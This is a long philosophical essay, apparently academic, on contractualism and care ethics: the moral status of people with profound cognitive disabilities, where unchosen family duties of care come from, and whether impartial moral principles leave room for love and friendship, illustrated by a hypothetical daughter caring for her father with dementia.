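The worry is most serious for theories in which the parties bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear how anyone would be appointed as a trustee, but this is not a great problem for Scanlon, whose trustee is imaginary and bargains with nobody. Real people still have to imagine what the trustee would say, though. In Luis's case, they are likely to be Ana, Marco or a member of staff, who all stand to gain or lose by the answer. Marco, for example, may sincerely conclude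 that his father doesn't mind being alone.

Even an unbiased trustee would need a standard for judging what is good for someone whose life is very different from their own. Kittay describes an incident at the home Sesha moved into in her early thirties. The director saw staff wheeling Sesha, wrapped in a towel, from the bathroom to her bedroom along a corridor where male residents and staff might see her. The director thought this slighted Sesha's dignity and had a more private room converted for her. Kittay admired this but wondered what exactly the director had perceived. Sesha may not have minded, and the director may have been projecting onto her the feelings of a woman without her disabilities. Even such a woman might not have cared much about privacy.

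Scanlon's standard does not settle the matter. Any woman has reason to want privacy, but it is not obvious that Sesha can benefit from it. If people can benefit only from what they notice, her trustee may have no objection to the corridor. If they can benefit from respect they never notice, the trustee can object, but the objection then comes from a view about dignity, and imagining what Sesha would reject adds nothing to it. The director seems to have been right, which suggests that a trustee needs some account of a good human life before judging what someone would reject.

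Luis's past raises a further difficulty. Suppose he never drank, on principle, but now reaches happily for Ana's glass of wine. A trustee for his former self would object to letting him have it, while a trustee for his present self might hand it to him. Asking what Luis would reject if he could understand the question may already favour his former self, and it comes close to the pretence of equality that Baier complained about.

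Francis and Silvers suggested in later work that a trustee could act as a "mental prosthesis". An artificial leg does some of what a missing leg would do, but its owner still decides where to walk. Similarly, a trustee could work out a disabled person's own idea of a good life by carefully drawing out their preferences and attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the trustee does all of the thinking, it is hard to see how any of it still belongs to the person. The objection seems right, but the proposal suits Luis quite well. He still pushes away porridge and calms down when Ana hums, so someone who watches him closely has some evidence of what he prefers.

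### Whether the trustee explains anything

Elmore thinks that we often do not need the trustee. He imagines having a son with a cognitive disability who gestures to him for a sandwich. It would be wrong to hit or ignore the boy, mainly, Elmore says, because of their relationship and the boy's capacity to be in one. That the boy belongs to a species whose members can normally assess reasons seems a rather weak reason by comparison, and nobody needs to consult an imaginary trustee to know that hitting him is wrong.

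A contractualist could reply that the same is true of the stranger drowning in the pond. The stranger's death explains why we should help, and talk of reasonable rejection may seem to add nothing. But when the stranger is an ordinary adult, contractualists can say that it adds respect for the stranger's ability to assess reasons, and the mutual recognition that Scanlon values. Sesha may lack this ability, and she would then be unable to take part in mutual recognition. Appealing to a trustee can produce the right verdicts about her, but the usual reason for caring about justifiability does not apply to her. This is perhaps the deepest problem with Scanlon's solution.

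The philosopher Matthew Talbert argues, and Elmore agrees, that contractualists ask what ordinary adults could reasonably reject, not what they actually object to. Each adult is therefore in effect their own trustee, which makes Sesha less different from other people. Still, Ana could come to understand an objection she had never thought of making, and could accept or dispute Marco's answer to it.

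The trustee is more useful when claims conflict. Suppose Ana badly needs a weekend away, but Luis becomes frightened when strangers look after him. His fear matters whether or not anyone imagines a trustee, but we also need to know how much it matters compared with her exhaustion. Contractualists can compare the two objections and look for a principle that answers both, perhaps one that requires the replacement carer to visit several times beforehand. So imagining a trustee may be a poor way to explain why Luis counts and still help us decide what to do once we accept that he does.

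Elmore himself thinks our duties to beings that cannot assess reasons come from our relationships with them, their capacity to form relationships, and the abilities that make this possible. He has a good reason for including the capacity as well as actual relationships. Scanlon describes a friend who would steal a stranger's kidney to save you. Such a friend just happens to like you and does not respect you as a person. Elmore thinks people who pamper dogs but eat pigs, which may be at least as intelligent, behave rather like this friend. He therefore extends the duties to every animal that can form relationships.

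This fits Luis well. Elmore notes that people with Alzheimer's may no longer recognise their families, but we still think their families have obligations to them. However, a human being who has no relationships, and too little awareness to form any, would fall outside Elmore's account. He keeps contractualism for ordinary adults, who can object to manipulation and to people making their decisions for them. This makes his theory less tidy, but it explains why it is permissible for Ana to hide Luis's tablets in his yoghurt now, although it would have been seriously wrong ten years ago.

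### Trust in place of bargaining

Silvers and Francis want to keep the social contract but change what its parties do. They agree with Nussbaum that a theory built on bargaining leaves out people who cannot bargain. But they argue that contracting depends more fundamentally on trust than on bargaining, an idea they take from Baier, who had used it against contract theories. They picture the social contract as a long process in which people come to rely on one another and develop principles that strengthen this reliance.

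Almost anyone can take part in such a process, because trusting does not require sophisticated reasoning. Silvers and Francis say that Sesha clearly can trust people, and can withdraw her trust when they turn out not to deserve it. They also cite George Pitcher's story of a feral dog that gradually came to trust the people who took it in. The dog could not have stated a principle, but it helped to shape the rules they all lived by, because the people had to learn what they must and must not do to keep its trust. Luis may do something similar when he stiffens in the hands of a carer who hurries him and relaxes with one who doesn't.

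Silvers and Francis also criticize care ethics. They think that both it and Nussbaum's capabilities approach usually portray disabled people as passive recipients of what others provide. In their own view, disabled people are active participants, and how a society treats them shows everyone else whether its commitment to justice is real.

Silvers and Francis give the example of sheltered workshops in the United States, which employed blind people to make brooms for much lower wages than ordinary jobs. Jacobus tenBroek, who founded the National Federation of the Blind, complained that these workers lacked unemployment insurance and minimum-wage protection. Silvers and Francis argue that the workshops damaged disabled people's confidence in the labour system and made employers less inclined to honour commitments to them. They say that an agreement people can trust must give everyone standing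 in how it develops and must not disadvantage people for being different.

The proposal makes it much easier to include people like Sesha, but trusting people are easy to exploit. Silvers and Francis concede that someone who trusts the other parties may not press for equal benefits. A dependant who is affectionate with everybody will be affectionate even with a careless carer, so their trust is weak evidence of how well the carer treats them. Silvers and Francis also acknowledge that people in a deep coma or a persistent vegetative state cannot trust anyone.

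They also rely heavily on how mistreating disabled people affects everyone's confidence in society. These effects are real, but they do not explain why secret abuse is wrong. If the night carer ties Luis down and he has forgotten it by morning, she has still wronged him, even though nobody trusts anyone any less.

### Kittay and McMahan on moral status

None of these proposals shows that every human being has the same moral status. McMahan and Kittay have argued about this for years. Their debate involves comparing disabled people with animals, which many people, including Kittay, find offensive.

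In *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005), McMahan defends "moral individualism", the view that how we may treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics, not on the groups they belong to. He accepts that some relationships matter, but thinks they give reasons only to the people in them. Ana has a reason that a stranger does not have, because Luis is her father. But McMahan holds that our basic reasons not to kill or harm someone must come from what that individual is like.

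In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan describes asking his students why it would be worse to kill one of them than to kill a squirrel outside the window. They always mention abilities such as self-consciousness, planning and language, and he cannot recall any of them answering that they are human. He thinks they are right. But if people have a higher status because of their higher abilities, human beings whose abilities are no greater than a chimpanzee's do not have that status on the same basis.

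Kittay questions whether we can say with any certainty that such human beings exist. McMahan replies that a human brain develops gradually. A fetus that has just become conscious has fewer abilities than an adult chimpanzee, and a genetic defect or injury could stop its development at that point. This is a good argument that there could be such people, but it does not identify any. Sesha loves music, and McMahan himself allows that someone who appreciates music may not belong in the category if no animal can do the same.

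McMahan rejects both of Scanlon's reasons for including everyone. He answers the argument from kinds by imagining that everyone has original sin except one woman, whom God has spared from it. If individuals shared the status of their kind, she would deserve hell like everyone else. Most people would say that a just God would judge her by what she herself is like.

McMahan objects to the argument from birth on the grounds that the tie it relies on could give reasons only to other humans. Intelligent Martians would have reason to respect Sesha only for her relatives' sake, much as we respect other people's pets. He also doubts that the tie matters even among humans, because belonging to the same species, unlike the bond between parent and child, is a purely biological relation. He compares it to belonging to the same race.

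Kittay argues that people get their moral worth from having "a place in a matrix of relationships embedded in social practices" (quoted in Häyry 2016, *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*). One of her examples is anencephaly, in which a baby is born without major parts of its brain. Parents mourn such a baby as their child, though nobody would mourn a tumour that had at first seemed to be a pregnancy. Kittay thinks the parents are right to mourn their baby this way, and she compares humanity to a family, whose members do not have to earn their place through intelligence.

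The most serious objection to McMahan is that his view leaves some human beings with far too little protection. He says that if we may kill an animal that nobody has a special relationship with to save several people, we may also kill a human being with similar abilities and no such relationships. An abandoned disabled child would then have less protection than any other child, although she needs it most. McMahan mainly wants us to treat animals much better, but the child would still have less protection than other people. The reasoning may also apply to the rest of us, since McMahan suggests that if there were beings as far above us as we are above animals, it might be permissible to sacrifice us for their sake.

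McMahan replies that people may not believe in equal status as firmly as they suppose. He knows of nobody who argues that the rest of us should make significant sacrifices to raise the well-being of people with the most limited capacities. This is uncomfortable but not very strong evidence, because rich people rarely make large sacrifices for the poor either, and few of them would say that the poor have a lower moral status.

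Kittay faces the opposite objection, that she favours our own kind for no good reason. Häyry observes that some people treat their pets as family, nursing them when they are ill and mourning them when they die. These animals seem to have a place in a web of relationships too, but Kittay does not give them full moral worth. If she answers that only humans belong to the human family, McMahan can reply that racists have made similar claims about their own race. Häyry adds that her argument becomes circular, because the ideal family meant to show why disabled people count already cares for all its disabled members.

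*Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* argues that most people with profound intellectual disabilities are persons in the full moral sense, and that any who are not deserve equal consideration because they have a special relation to persons. This view secures equality without exaggerating anyone's abilities. But its defenders still have to explain why this relation protects a human being whom nobody loves but not a much-loved dog.

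### What would settle the dispute

Better brain scans and better ways of communicating could show that very few people, if any, have capacities as limited as McMahan describes, but this would not settle what we owe to those few. Häyry argues that neither theory supports its author's conclusions, and that both rest on earlier convictions about who must count as a moral equal. He thinks philosophers should discuss these convictions directly.

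One way to separate the explanations is to imagine that a disabled child with roughly the abilities of a chimpanzee is the last human being alive, and that some decent Martians find her. If they may treat her just as they may treat a chimpanzee, McMahan is right. If they owe her more, we need an explanation that does not depend on her abilities, on anyone's attachment to her, or on kinship or shared species with the Martians.

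Scanlon's argument from kinds would then be the only explanation left of those above, so its defenders would have to answer McMahan's example of original sin. They could say that the example concerns punishment, which people must deserve individually, while protection may not have to be deserved. This reply weakens the analogy but does not explain why belonging to a kind should protect anyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a strong presumption that every human being has full moral status, so carers do not have to settle whether a particular person has it. People easily underestimate the abilities of those who cannot speak, and the consequences of a mistake are terrible. Treating someone as able to respond also makes them more likely to respond. Families and professionals report that the more time they spend with people who at first seemed unreachable, the more they notice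 about those people's moods and wishes.

Contractualists have their own reason to adopt this presumption. Some people who seem unaware may understand a great deal, and they would have an overwhelming objection to any principle that let others exclude them because of an unreliable test. Since nobody can tell which people these are, the principle has to protect everyone who might be one of them, including Sesha, and Luis on his worst days. This reasoning does not extend to a baby with anencephaly, because such a mistake is very unlikely there, so anyone who thinks we can wrong that baby still needs Kittay's argument or Scanlon's.

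## Where unchosen duties of care come from

Suppose everyone agrees that Luis matters morally, and that anyone responsible for him wrongs him by leaving him hungry. That does not explain why his daughter Ana is responsible for him. She never promised to look after him, and nobody expects her to look after the other old men in her town who have dementia.

A natural duty is one that everyone owes to everyone else simply as persons, such as the duty not to injure people. Ana's duty to Luis looks like a special obligation, which people owe only to those they have some relationship with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains why unchosen special obligations trouble many philosophers. People who make promises take on the burden themselves, but nobody chooses their family, and it is hard to see why such luck should give some people extra duties.

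Chadha-Sridhar (2026) compares care ethicists' answers to the question in her title, *Why Do We Owe Duties to Care?* She defines a duty as something we can blame people for not doing. Having a good reason to do something is not enough to make it a duty, since someone may have a very good reason to risk her life for a friend but deserve no blame if she doesn't. She calls care ethicists voluntarists if they trace duties of care to something the carer has voluntarily done, and non-voluntarists if they do not.

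### Owing care because one has received it

Voluntarists can argue that Ana committed herself by relying on other people's care, even if she never agreed to look after Luis. Engster, the care theorist who criticised Bhandary, gives an argument of this kind in *Care Ethics and Animal Welfare* (2006). We all value staying alive, keeping our basic abilities and avoiding pain, and none of us can do this without help. When we are in need, we therefore claim that others should help us, if only by crying or calling out.

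Engster thinks this claim commits us to a general principle that people who can help others in need ought to do so. Claiming help from our mothers alone would not be enough, because we cannot know in advance who will be at hand, and because anyone who looks after us also relies on other people. Everyone has relied on the principle, so people contradict themselves if they reject it when somebody else is in need. Engster calls this the "principle of consistent dependency". It does not require people to put themselves in significant danger, seriously damage their long-term well-being or neglect others who depend on them, so it would already limit what Ana has to do.

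Chadha-Sridhar replies that someone could refuse to help without contradicting himself. A man who says that he demands care from nobody and will pay for whatever he needs would be selfish but coherent. Engster can point out that this man must have cried for help as a baby. But a crying baby wants help without asserting any principle about who owes it, so the adult isn't contradicting any earlier claim.

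Chadha-Sridhar thinks the argument is more plausible if it appeals to fairness. Caring is then a cooperative scheme that benefits everybody, and people who take from it without doing their share are free riders. Baier, who made a similar argument in *The Commons of the Mind* (1997), called such free riding "at best churlish, at worst manifestly unjust".

Chadha-Sridhar argues against the fairness version on the grounds that benefits from a scheme create obligations only for those who accept them voluntarily. She adds that many people have received care only as small children or in frail old age. People like Luis, who need the most care, cannot voluntarily accept it at all.

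She also thinks people who did accept care may have an answer. One might say that his carer was paid, and another that nobody looked after her when she needed it. The first answer seems weak, because the wage does not repay whoever brought the carer up. The second is stronger, but few people would excuse the neglected woman from feeding her own child.

Her remaining objection is that basing duties of care on fairness would make them depend on how much care people have used. If Ana had spent years in hospital as a girl and her brother Marco had hardly been ill, then on that view he would owe less than she would, even if he were just as able to help.

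Fairness also does not explain why Ana owes care to Luis in particular. She could put back what she has taken from the scheme by looking after a neighbour. A promise to her mother to take care of him would explain it, but most people who look after their parents have made no such promise.

### Vulnerability and need

Robert Goodin, a political theorist whose work care ethicists often use, rejected voluntarism in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985). He argued that our special responsibilities to family, friends and clients come from their vulnerability to us, not from any commitment we have made. His general principle, reproduced in the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle*, is that we acquire special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that they are specially vulnerable to our choices and actions or depend on them.

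Vulnerability in this sense comes in degrees. Lotz (2017) explains that I am more vulnerable to you the more control you have over what happens to me, and the more I stand to lose. Luis is therefore much more vulnerable to Ana, who has his keys and manages his tablets, than to a stranger across town. This explains why Ana owes him more than the stranger does, but it seems to excuse Marco. He has little day-to-day control over his father's life because he moved abroad, and if he stopped ringing he would have even less.

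Goodin partly answers this in a passage about children that the blog post *Parental Responsibility* quotes. Somebody has to look after children because they are so vulnerable for so long, but society settles who that will be, through custom or law.

The philosopher Nellie Wieland argues in *Parental Obligation* that parents have a duty to care for their children because they are uniquely able to help and to harm them. In her view, parents have this duty even if they did not choose to become parents and get nothing out of it. She accepts that the duty may be unfair to them but denies that it is unjust.

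Wieland does not extend her argument to grown children, because she thinks parents can do their children far more harm by neglecting them than anyone does by neglecting a parent or a brother. She also imagines a sick man who demands care from his biological child, an adult who has never met him. The adult could rightly refuse, so Ana's duty to care for Luis cannot come from being his biological daughter.

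Against accounts like Goodin's, Chadha-Sridhar argues that no moral conclusion follows from a social fact alone. Luis's dependence on Ana shows that she ought to help him only if people ought to help those who depend on them. Goodin avoids this mistake because he states a moral principle. But as Engster also complains, he assumes that other people's vulnerability matters without explaining why.

Other non-voluntarists therefore start from a natural duty to help people in need. Chadha-Sridhar places Stephanie Collins here, although Collins's slogan is that dependency relationships generate responsibilities. Collins (2015), in *The Core of Care Ethics*, states the idea precisely. One person has a responsibility to another if

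1. the other person has an important interest that is unfulfilled;
2. the first person is sufficiently capable of fulfilling it;
3. the most effective way for the first person to do so is not too costly.

The responsibility is stronger if helping would also burden this person less than it would burden anyone else. Two strangers can meet these conditions as easily as a father and daughter can.

The clause about who can help at the lowest cost gives Ana more responsibility than Marco. If she earns less than he does, her low pay helps create her duty, which is a version of Hamrouni's worry about couples. Collins could reply that cost includes more than lost wages. Ana also loses sleep, friends and a pension, and Marco could pay for a good deal of relief for her without losing any of these.

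Collins's conditions also fit Luis's case awkwardly because he needs someone day and night, which may be more than one person can manage. *The scope of dependence-based duties* adds a separate principle for cases where several people could meet an important interest by responding to one another. Ana, Marco and a few neighbours might be such a group.

Engster, in *Stephanie Collins, The Core of Care Ethics*, objects that the principle demands too much. Suppose a neighbour's child asks you to take her to church because her mother has had to go to work. You were only going to watch sport on television, and you are probably the person best placed to help. It would be nice of you to drive her, but Engster doubts that you have a duty to. If you do, you may also have a duty to help your other neighbours prune their roses. He suggests a narrower definition of the interests that matter. This would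 remove any duty to help with the roses, but a duty to meet serious needs would still not explain why Ana should meet Luis's needs before those of other old men.

### A duty that a relationship triggers

Chadha-Sridhar combines the two non-voluntarist answers. She thinks that everyone has a natural duty to meet other people's compelling needs when the burden of doing so is acceptable. A need is compelling if someone will suffer significant harm unless it is met. But the duty stays dormant until a relationship of dependence triggers it.

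Chadha-Sridhar takes the idea of triggering from the philosopher David Enoch. When a pedestrian steps into the road, drivers acquire a reason to stop, but only because they already had a reason to stop if anyone stepped out. By contrast, a request to eat an orange every Friday gives someone a new reason. In her view, Luis's dependence on Ana resembles the pedestrian's step because it activates an existing duty, so Chadha-Sridhar does not have to derive a duty from a bare social fact.

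The tie can arise by chance, as in Kittay's example of someone who comes across a bleeding stranger when nobody else is around. Usually, though, several people could help. If three neighbours could all feed a hungry child, each may assume that another will, and the child goes without. Societies avoid this through laws and customs that settle who looks after whom, creating what Chadha-Sridhar calls socially codified relationships.

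Suppose a passer-by finds Luis wandering in the road in his pyjamas. He urgently needs help, helping him takes little effort, and nobody else is there, so she has to get him to safety. But she does not have to come back the next day, because Luis no longer depends on her once Ana has taken over.

The implications of Chadha-Sridhar's view for Ana are less clear. Custom singles her out to care for Luis because she is his daughter, and his need is compelling. But Chadha-Sridhar thinks the duty lapses when caring would leave the carer significantly worse off. In one of her examples, a family can no longer pay the woman who looks after their sick daughter, and the woman is free to leave, however fond of them she is. Ana has given up her income too. Chadha-Sridhar allows that people in very close relationships may have to make greater sacrifices, so Ana probably owes Luis much of his care, but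 perhaps not all of it.

Chadha-Sridhar adds that a relationship triggers no duty if it results from an excessively unjust way of assigning care. She imagines a society whose laws make women care for men but not the reverse, and says a woman who objected would deserve praise. If Ana is looking after Luis only because everyone expects it of daughters, this condition may release her. That seems too quick, because Luis did not invent the custom and still needs to eat. A better view is that the injustice gives Ana a strong claim to help from Marco and the state, but she may not simply leave her father. Chadha-Sridhar might get the same result by treating Ana, who is in the house when Luis needs to eat, like the person who finds the bleeding stranger.

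The condition works even less well for Marco. He knows about his father's needs and could help without great hardship. But if custom excuses sons, no codified relationship makes Luis dependent on Marco, and nothing triggers Marco's duty. The clause about injustice can release people from duties that unjust customs assign, but it cannot give anyone the duties that a just custom would have assigned. Marco might still have to pay his share of public services for old people, but he would owe that to Luis no more than to anyone else's father.

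*Private Dependence, Public Personhood* makes a similar complaint about Kittay's nested obligations, arguing that she treats private relationships of care as though they existed before politics, and that this harms women and disabled people. A theory that starts from existing relationships needs some way of judging how people came to be in them.

### Which principles people could reject

Scanlon's method offers one, because it compares possible principles and does not have to start from custom. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* argues that contractualists cannot explain even the duty to rescue a stranger. It points out that a traveller's duty to rescue a foreigner is as strong as the duty to rescue a fellow citizen, so the duty cannot come from a contract among citizens. This is a good argument against theories based on such a contract, but in Scanlon's theory a foreigner has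 the same objection to being left to drown as anyone else.

If a society left care entirely to volunteers, Luis's trustee would object that his meals would depend on whether somebody happened to love him. Wieland makes the same point about children, whose care cannot rely on "a coincidence between parental affection and a child's need". Ana could object too, because the work would again fall on whoever loved Luis most.

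Marco would reply that he has good reason to want control over his own time and money, and that any other principle would impose duties he never accepted. This is a real objection, and it rules out principles that would let other people run his life. But discussions of how much morality demands tend to focus on those who make sacrifices, and Scanlon says we must also ask whether the people who would otherwise go without could accept that. Marco stands to lose some money and a few weeks a year, while someone in Luis's position could lose everything. Marco's objection is therefore much weaker than the one made on Luis's behalf, and Luis's trustee can reasonably reject the volunteer principle.

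This gives contractualists an unchosen duty of care, which depends on comparing Marco's reasons with Luis's. Scanlon contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who held that each person must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a moral rule to no rule. On Gaus's view, a single person who thought that some people did not deserve help could block a duty to help them. Scanlon asks what has become of respect for the people whose needs this person dismisses.

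A rule that care falls on whoever is best placed to give it would be clear, and would often give Luis a carer who knows him. But Ana could object that it might take over her life because she happens to live nearby, and that Marco could escape it by moving away. Wieland describes a much worse case, that of the roughly 20,000 children born after the Rwandan genocide to women whom attackers had raped. Orphanages offered these children a grim future, so their mothers may have been the people best placed to look after them. Yet Wieland finds it hard to believe that a mother in this position had to keep the child.

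A contractualist can explain why. The mother has an overwhelming objection to a principle that leaves everything to her, and the child has an overwhelming objection to being abandoned. A principle that requires other people to provide a decent home would answer both objections and place a much smaller burden on each of those people. Such a principle may not help a woman whose neighbours are dead and whose government does nothing, but it does show that the blame should fall mainly on those who could have helped and did not.

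The remaining possibility is to share the burden among everyone able to contribute money or work. Taxpayers could object to the cost, but each would lose little, and any of them might one day need care or have to give it. Comparing objections thus leads to something close to Kittay's doulia. Luis's trustee could still object if sharing the burden meant a different stranger at the bedside every morning, because people with dementia have good reason to want a few familiar carers.

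So the most defensible principle would probably pool the costs and much of the labour, and leave relatives a limited part that they can do better than strangers. It would also need to specify in advance which relatives are responsible, so that they do not all wait for one another. Grown children are a sensible default when they have had a decent relationship with the parent. A son whose father beat him could reasonably reject a principle that ignored this, and so could the adult in Wieland's example whose father had always been absent.

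Marco has no such excuse. He may know too little about Luis's habits to replace Ana for long, but he can pay for help, learn what his father needs and take over for part of the year. If he refuses, his part of the work falls on Ana, which gives her an objection that she would not have to a stranger's refusal. Marco therefore owes more than a stranger does, even in a country where custom excuses sons.

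### How much Ana has to do

Pooling also helps with the objection that contractualism demands too much. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argues that we end up with extremely demanding duties if we compare the objections of people who need help with those of people who would have to give it. Scanlon accepts that this is a problem. If we compare only Ana's tiredness with Luis's terror at being alone, Ana will have to stay every night until she collapses.

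But when other people do their share, Luis is not alone if Ana leaves. He can object to her taking the weekend off because he will have a carer he likes less, but Ana's need for rest can outweigh that. A limit on her work is then easy to justify, as a householder beside Scanlon's dangerous pond can demand that others help put up a fence.

The case is harder when nobody else helps. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* holds that when several people could carry out a rescue, the responsibility belongs to all of them until a fair procedure divides it. Justice then requires only that each person do their own share, although they may have a humanitarian duty to cover for those who don't do theirs. On this view, Ana might finish her share on Friday and leave Luis by himself without violating his rights.

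A contractualist should reject that result, because Luis's trustee has an overwhelming objection to any principle that lets his only carer abandon him. Ana may stop only once she has got him to a hospital or made social services take responsibility for him. This limits how long other people can exploit her conscience, though she could still have to care for him through a whole weekend before anyone takes over.

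We can't work out from this how many hours Ana owes. Scanlon doubts that facts about reasons are fully determinate, so there may be no exact answer. Engster and Chadha-Sridhar are no more precise about when caring is too great a burden.

### Need or principle

Care ethicists can accept nearly all of these verdicts and still think that contractualists explain them backwards. They think Ana has to feed Luis because he is hungry and depends on her, and that the principle adds as little as Elmore thought the trustee did. On their view, she would have to feed him even if the two of them were the last people on earth.

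A contractualist would agree, because Luis's hunger is what gives his trustee such a strong objection. The principle is meant to show when one person's need obliges another to help, and how much help it can require. Care ethicists need an account of this too. Once they add that the burden of helping must be acceptable, they have to compare Ana's burden with Luis's need and ask who else could help. In most cases the two views seem to differ only in how they explain the duty.

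The two accounts can reach different verdicts when everyone's needs are met. Suppose Ana has savings, good health and a gift for looking after people. She is coping well, Luis is thriving, and Marco still does nothing. Under Collins's principle, Marco has no duty to Luis, whose important interests are all fulfilled, or to Ana, who has no compelling need. Yet Ana could reasonably reject a principle that let one child leave all the work to another merely because the other could bear it. Contractualists can therefore say that Marco wrongs his sister. Held's presumption that parents should share the work equally suggests that some care ethicists would want to agree. To do so, they must accept that people can owe each other a fair division of care even when everyone has the care they need.

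## Whether general principles leave room for love and a caring attitude

Even if Ana and Marco divided the work fairly, they could still disagree with contractualists about what matters most, because Ana loves her father, Luis. If principles must be ones nobody could reasonably reject, strangers in greater need than Luis might be able to reject any principle that lets Ana put him first. And if principles cover only what people do, a daughter who washed and fed her father without caring about him would seem to satisfy them completely.

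### Scanlon's two-way argument

Scanlon thinks that moral requirements normally override a person's other reasons. He therefore has to show that people who accept this can still have close friends, since few would take morality so seriously if it meant losing their friendships. He argues for this by considering both what morality requires and what friendship involves.

Scanlon argues that any friendship worth having already includes respect for strangers. In his example, a friend who would steal a stranger's kidney for you likes you but doesn't respect you as a person. A good friend does both, and because strangers are persons too, that respect extends to them. So your friendship loses nothing when a friend refuses to rob a stranger for your sake.

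Scanlon argues that moral principles have to leave room for friendship. People have good reason to want to give their friends special attention, and nobody could have friends while living by a principle of strict neutrality between friends and strangers, so they could reject such a principle. Scanlon also thinks that people need to be able to count on what they value. Privacy is worth little if the neighbours merely happen not to listen to your phone calls, and someone who wants to support a friend likewise needs to know in advance that she is allowed to.

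Scanlon's Rescue Principle is the hardest principle to reconcile with friendship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it says that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if this would take only a slight or moderate sacrifice. The principle leaves plenty of room for friendship if letting a friend down is a large sacrifice. Otherwise, people with time or money to spare may have to neglect their friends constantly, because somebody is always in desperate need.

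### A friend's leg and a stranger's kidney

Purdy (2022) argues in *A Critique of Scanlon's Contractualism* that Scanlon fails to show that morality and friendship are compatible. Friendship comes in degrees. A colleague who would have lunch with you but would not read a draft of your paper may be an okay friend. One who would read it may be a good friend, and one who would also pick you up from the airport at two in the morning may be a best friend. Purdy thinks Scanlon has to protect good friendships as well as okay ones.

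Suppose that two strangers, Abby and Bane, are about to have accidents, and you can easily prevent either one but not both. Abby will lose a kidney and Bane will break a leg. You have to help Abby, because her injury is worse. If your friend Bruce were in Bane's place, Scanlon would almost certainly want to say that you may save Bruce's leg, since failing a friend at such a moment is more than a moderate sacrifice.

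Purdy asks what explains this permission, given that friendship does not always create one. You may not steal a kidney for Bruce even to save his life. One explanation is that stealing a kidney harms someone, whereas leaving Abby to her accident only withholds help, but this explanation has exceptions in both directions. If an alligator is about to kill a stranger called Chris, you clearly have to save him, even if your friend Dolly is across the lagoon and will see you wave only if you do it now. Waving to her instead would only withhold help from Chris. And if you cannot avoid stepping on either a friend's gouty toes or a stranger's, you may step on the stranger's, although this harms them and even if their gout is worse.

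Perhaps friendship can make up for a small difference between two harms but not for a large one. Losing a kidney is somewhat worse than breaking a leg, while death is vastly worse than missing a wave. Purdy objects that we would need an independent way to measure the harms, and that the suggestion gives the wrong answer when a friend asks to borrow 50 dollars to run her air conditioning during a heatwave. A charity could use the same money to help people who lack food and clean water. Their need is far greater, but forbidding the loan would be very demanding. A fixed ranking of reasons also fails, because friendship would have to rank above a stranger's terrible suffering when Bruce is in danger and below it when Dolly is waiting for a wave.

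Purdy concludes that Scanlon is relying on unexplained intuitions about each case. This is awkward for Scanlon, who thinks moral judgements need reasons behind them. We can see that something is beautiful or funny without knowing why, but someone who thinks an act is wrong is under pressure to explain what is wrong with it or withdraw the judgement.

Some of these differences seem easier to explain than Purdy allows. People have strong reason to want secure control over their own bodies, so they can reject a principle that lets other people's friends take their kidneys. Dolly loses almost nothing if you don't wave, and she would be horrified if you did. The loan is different because people will still need clean water after you have given away 50 dollars. If you had to give whenever a stranger needed the money more, you would soon have nothing left for any friend. These explanations rest on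 reasons that anyone in the situation would have, as Scanlon's method requires, but they do not determine how bad Abby's injury would have to be before you had to leave Bruce to break his leg.

Scanlon never promised a formula, and Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, points out that it takes judgement to apply Scanlon's principles. Adams worries that this makes the theory circular, because to decide that Abby cannot reasonably object, we may already have to think that it is right to let people help their friends first. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon says that the main difficulty for his theory is how much moral content these judgements about reasons already have, and that he is still struggling with it. Care ethicists who weigh Luis's needs against Ana's burden rely on judgement just as much, though most of them do not claim to explain what wrongness is.

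### Whether only "okay" friendship is safe

Purdy also argues that, under Scanlon's theory, friendship could hardly ever change what morality requires. Scanlon holds that a good friend does not expect you to do anything immoral. So if morality requires you to save Abby, your friend Bruce should want you to save her, and it is hard to see how his friendship with you could be a reason to object to that requirement.

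This part of the argument seems hasty, because people can be ready to obey a rule and still have reasons to want a different one. Housemates who will keep to whatever rules the house adopts can still object to a proposed rule against visitors. Likewise, Bruce can accept whatever principle turns out to be justified and still point out, when we compare principles, how much people gain from having friends who put them first.

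It is harder to show that this objection is strong enough. Scanlon's own examples are principles that would make friendship impossible, and a principle that requires you to save Abby's kidney does not do that. You can save it, then drive Bruce to the hospital and take him to physiotherapy afterwards. Your only complaint is that you could not be as good a friend as you might have been, which seems minor compared with losing a kidney. Purdy concludes that contractualism guarantees only okay friendship, and that it would protect good friendship only if everyone's more basic needs were already met. In a dissertation on the same problem, Purdy suggests that an Aristotelian virtue ethics is more likely to make room for friendship, provided it has a suitable account of friendships based on character.

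The argument is less of a threat to Ana than to Bruce's friend. Purdy allows that a parent could plausibly reject a principle that required them to save Abby's kidney instead of their own child's leg. Parents are responsible for their children's well-being, so even an okay parent has to do more than an okay friend. Something similar is plausible for Ana, because Luis relies on her for nearly everything. But Purdy thinks it would probably be wrong for parents to buy their children luxuries while other people are in need, and much of what Ana does out of love goes beyond Luis's needs. Suppose she spends 50 dollars on a taxi to take him to the sea, because he used to swim there. He doesn't need the trip, and the money could have provided someone else with clean water.

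### Living under a principle for decades

A contractualist can reply that Ana is defending more than one afternoon by the sea, because the principle she objects to would apply to every such afternoon for the rest of her life. If she always had to help whoever needed it most, she could never plan anything with her father, and he could rely on her only when nobody anywhere was worse off. Scanlon similarly thinks a principle of strict impartiality would be intolerably intrusive for everyone.

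Purdy anticipates this reply and doubts that losing good friendship would be nearly as intrusive, since people would still run their own lives and have friends of some kind. This seems to understate the loss. Someone who has many pleasant acquaintances but nobody who would put her first in an emergency lacks one of the main things people want from friendship. Purdy makes much the same point by saying that no number of okay friendships could replace the best ones.

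Thinking about whole lives helps most when people could be either the friend who is saved or the stranger who is passed over. Abby has friends too, and over a lifetime she may be both. A permission to help friends first therefore has benefits as well as disadvantages for her. She could still reject a permission to save a friend from a bruise rather than save her kidney. She has much less reason to reject one that applies only when the friend also faces a serious injury.

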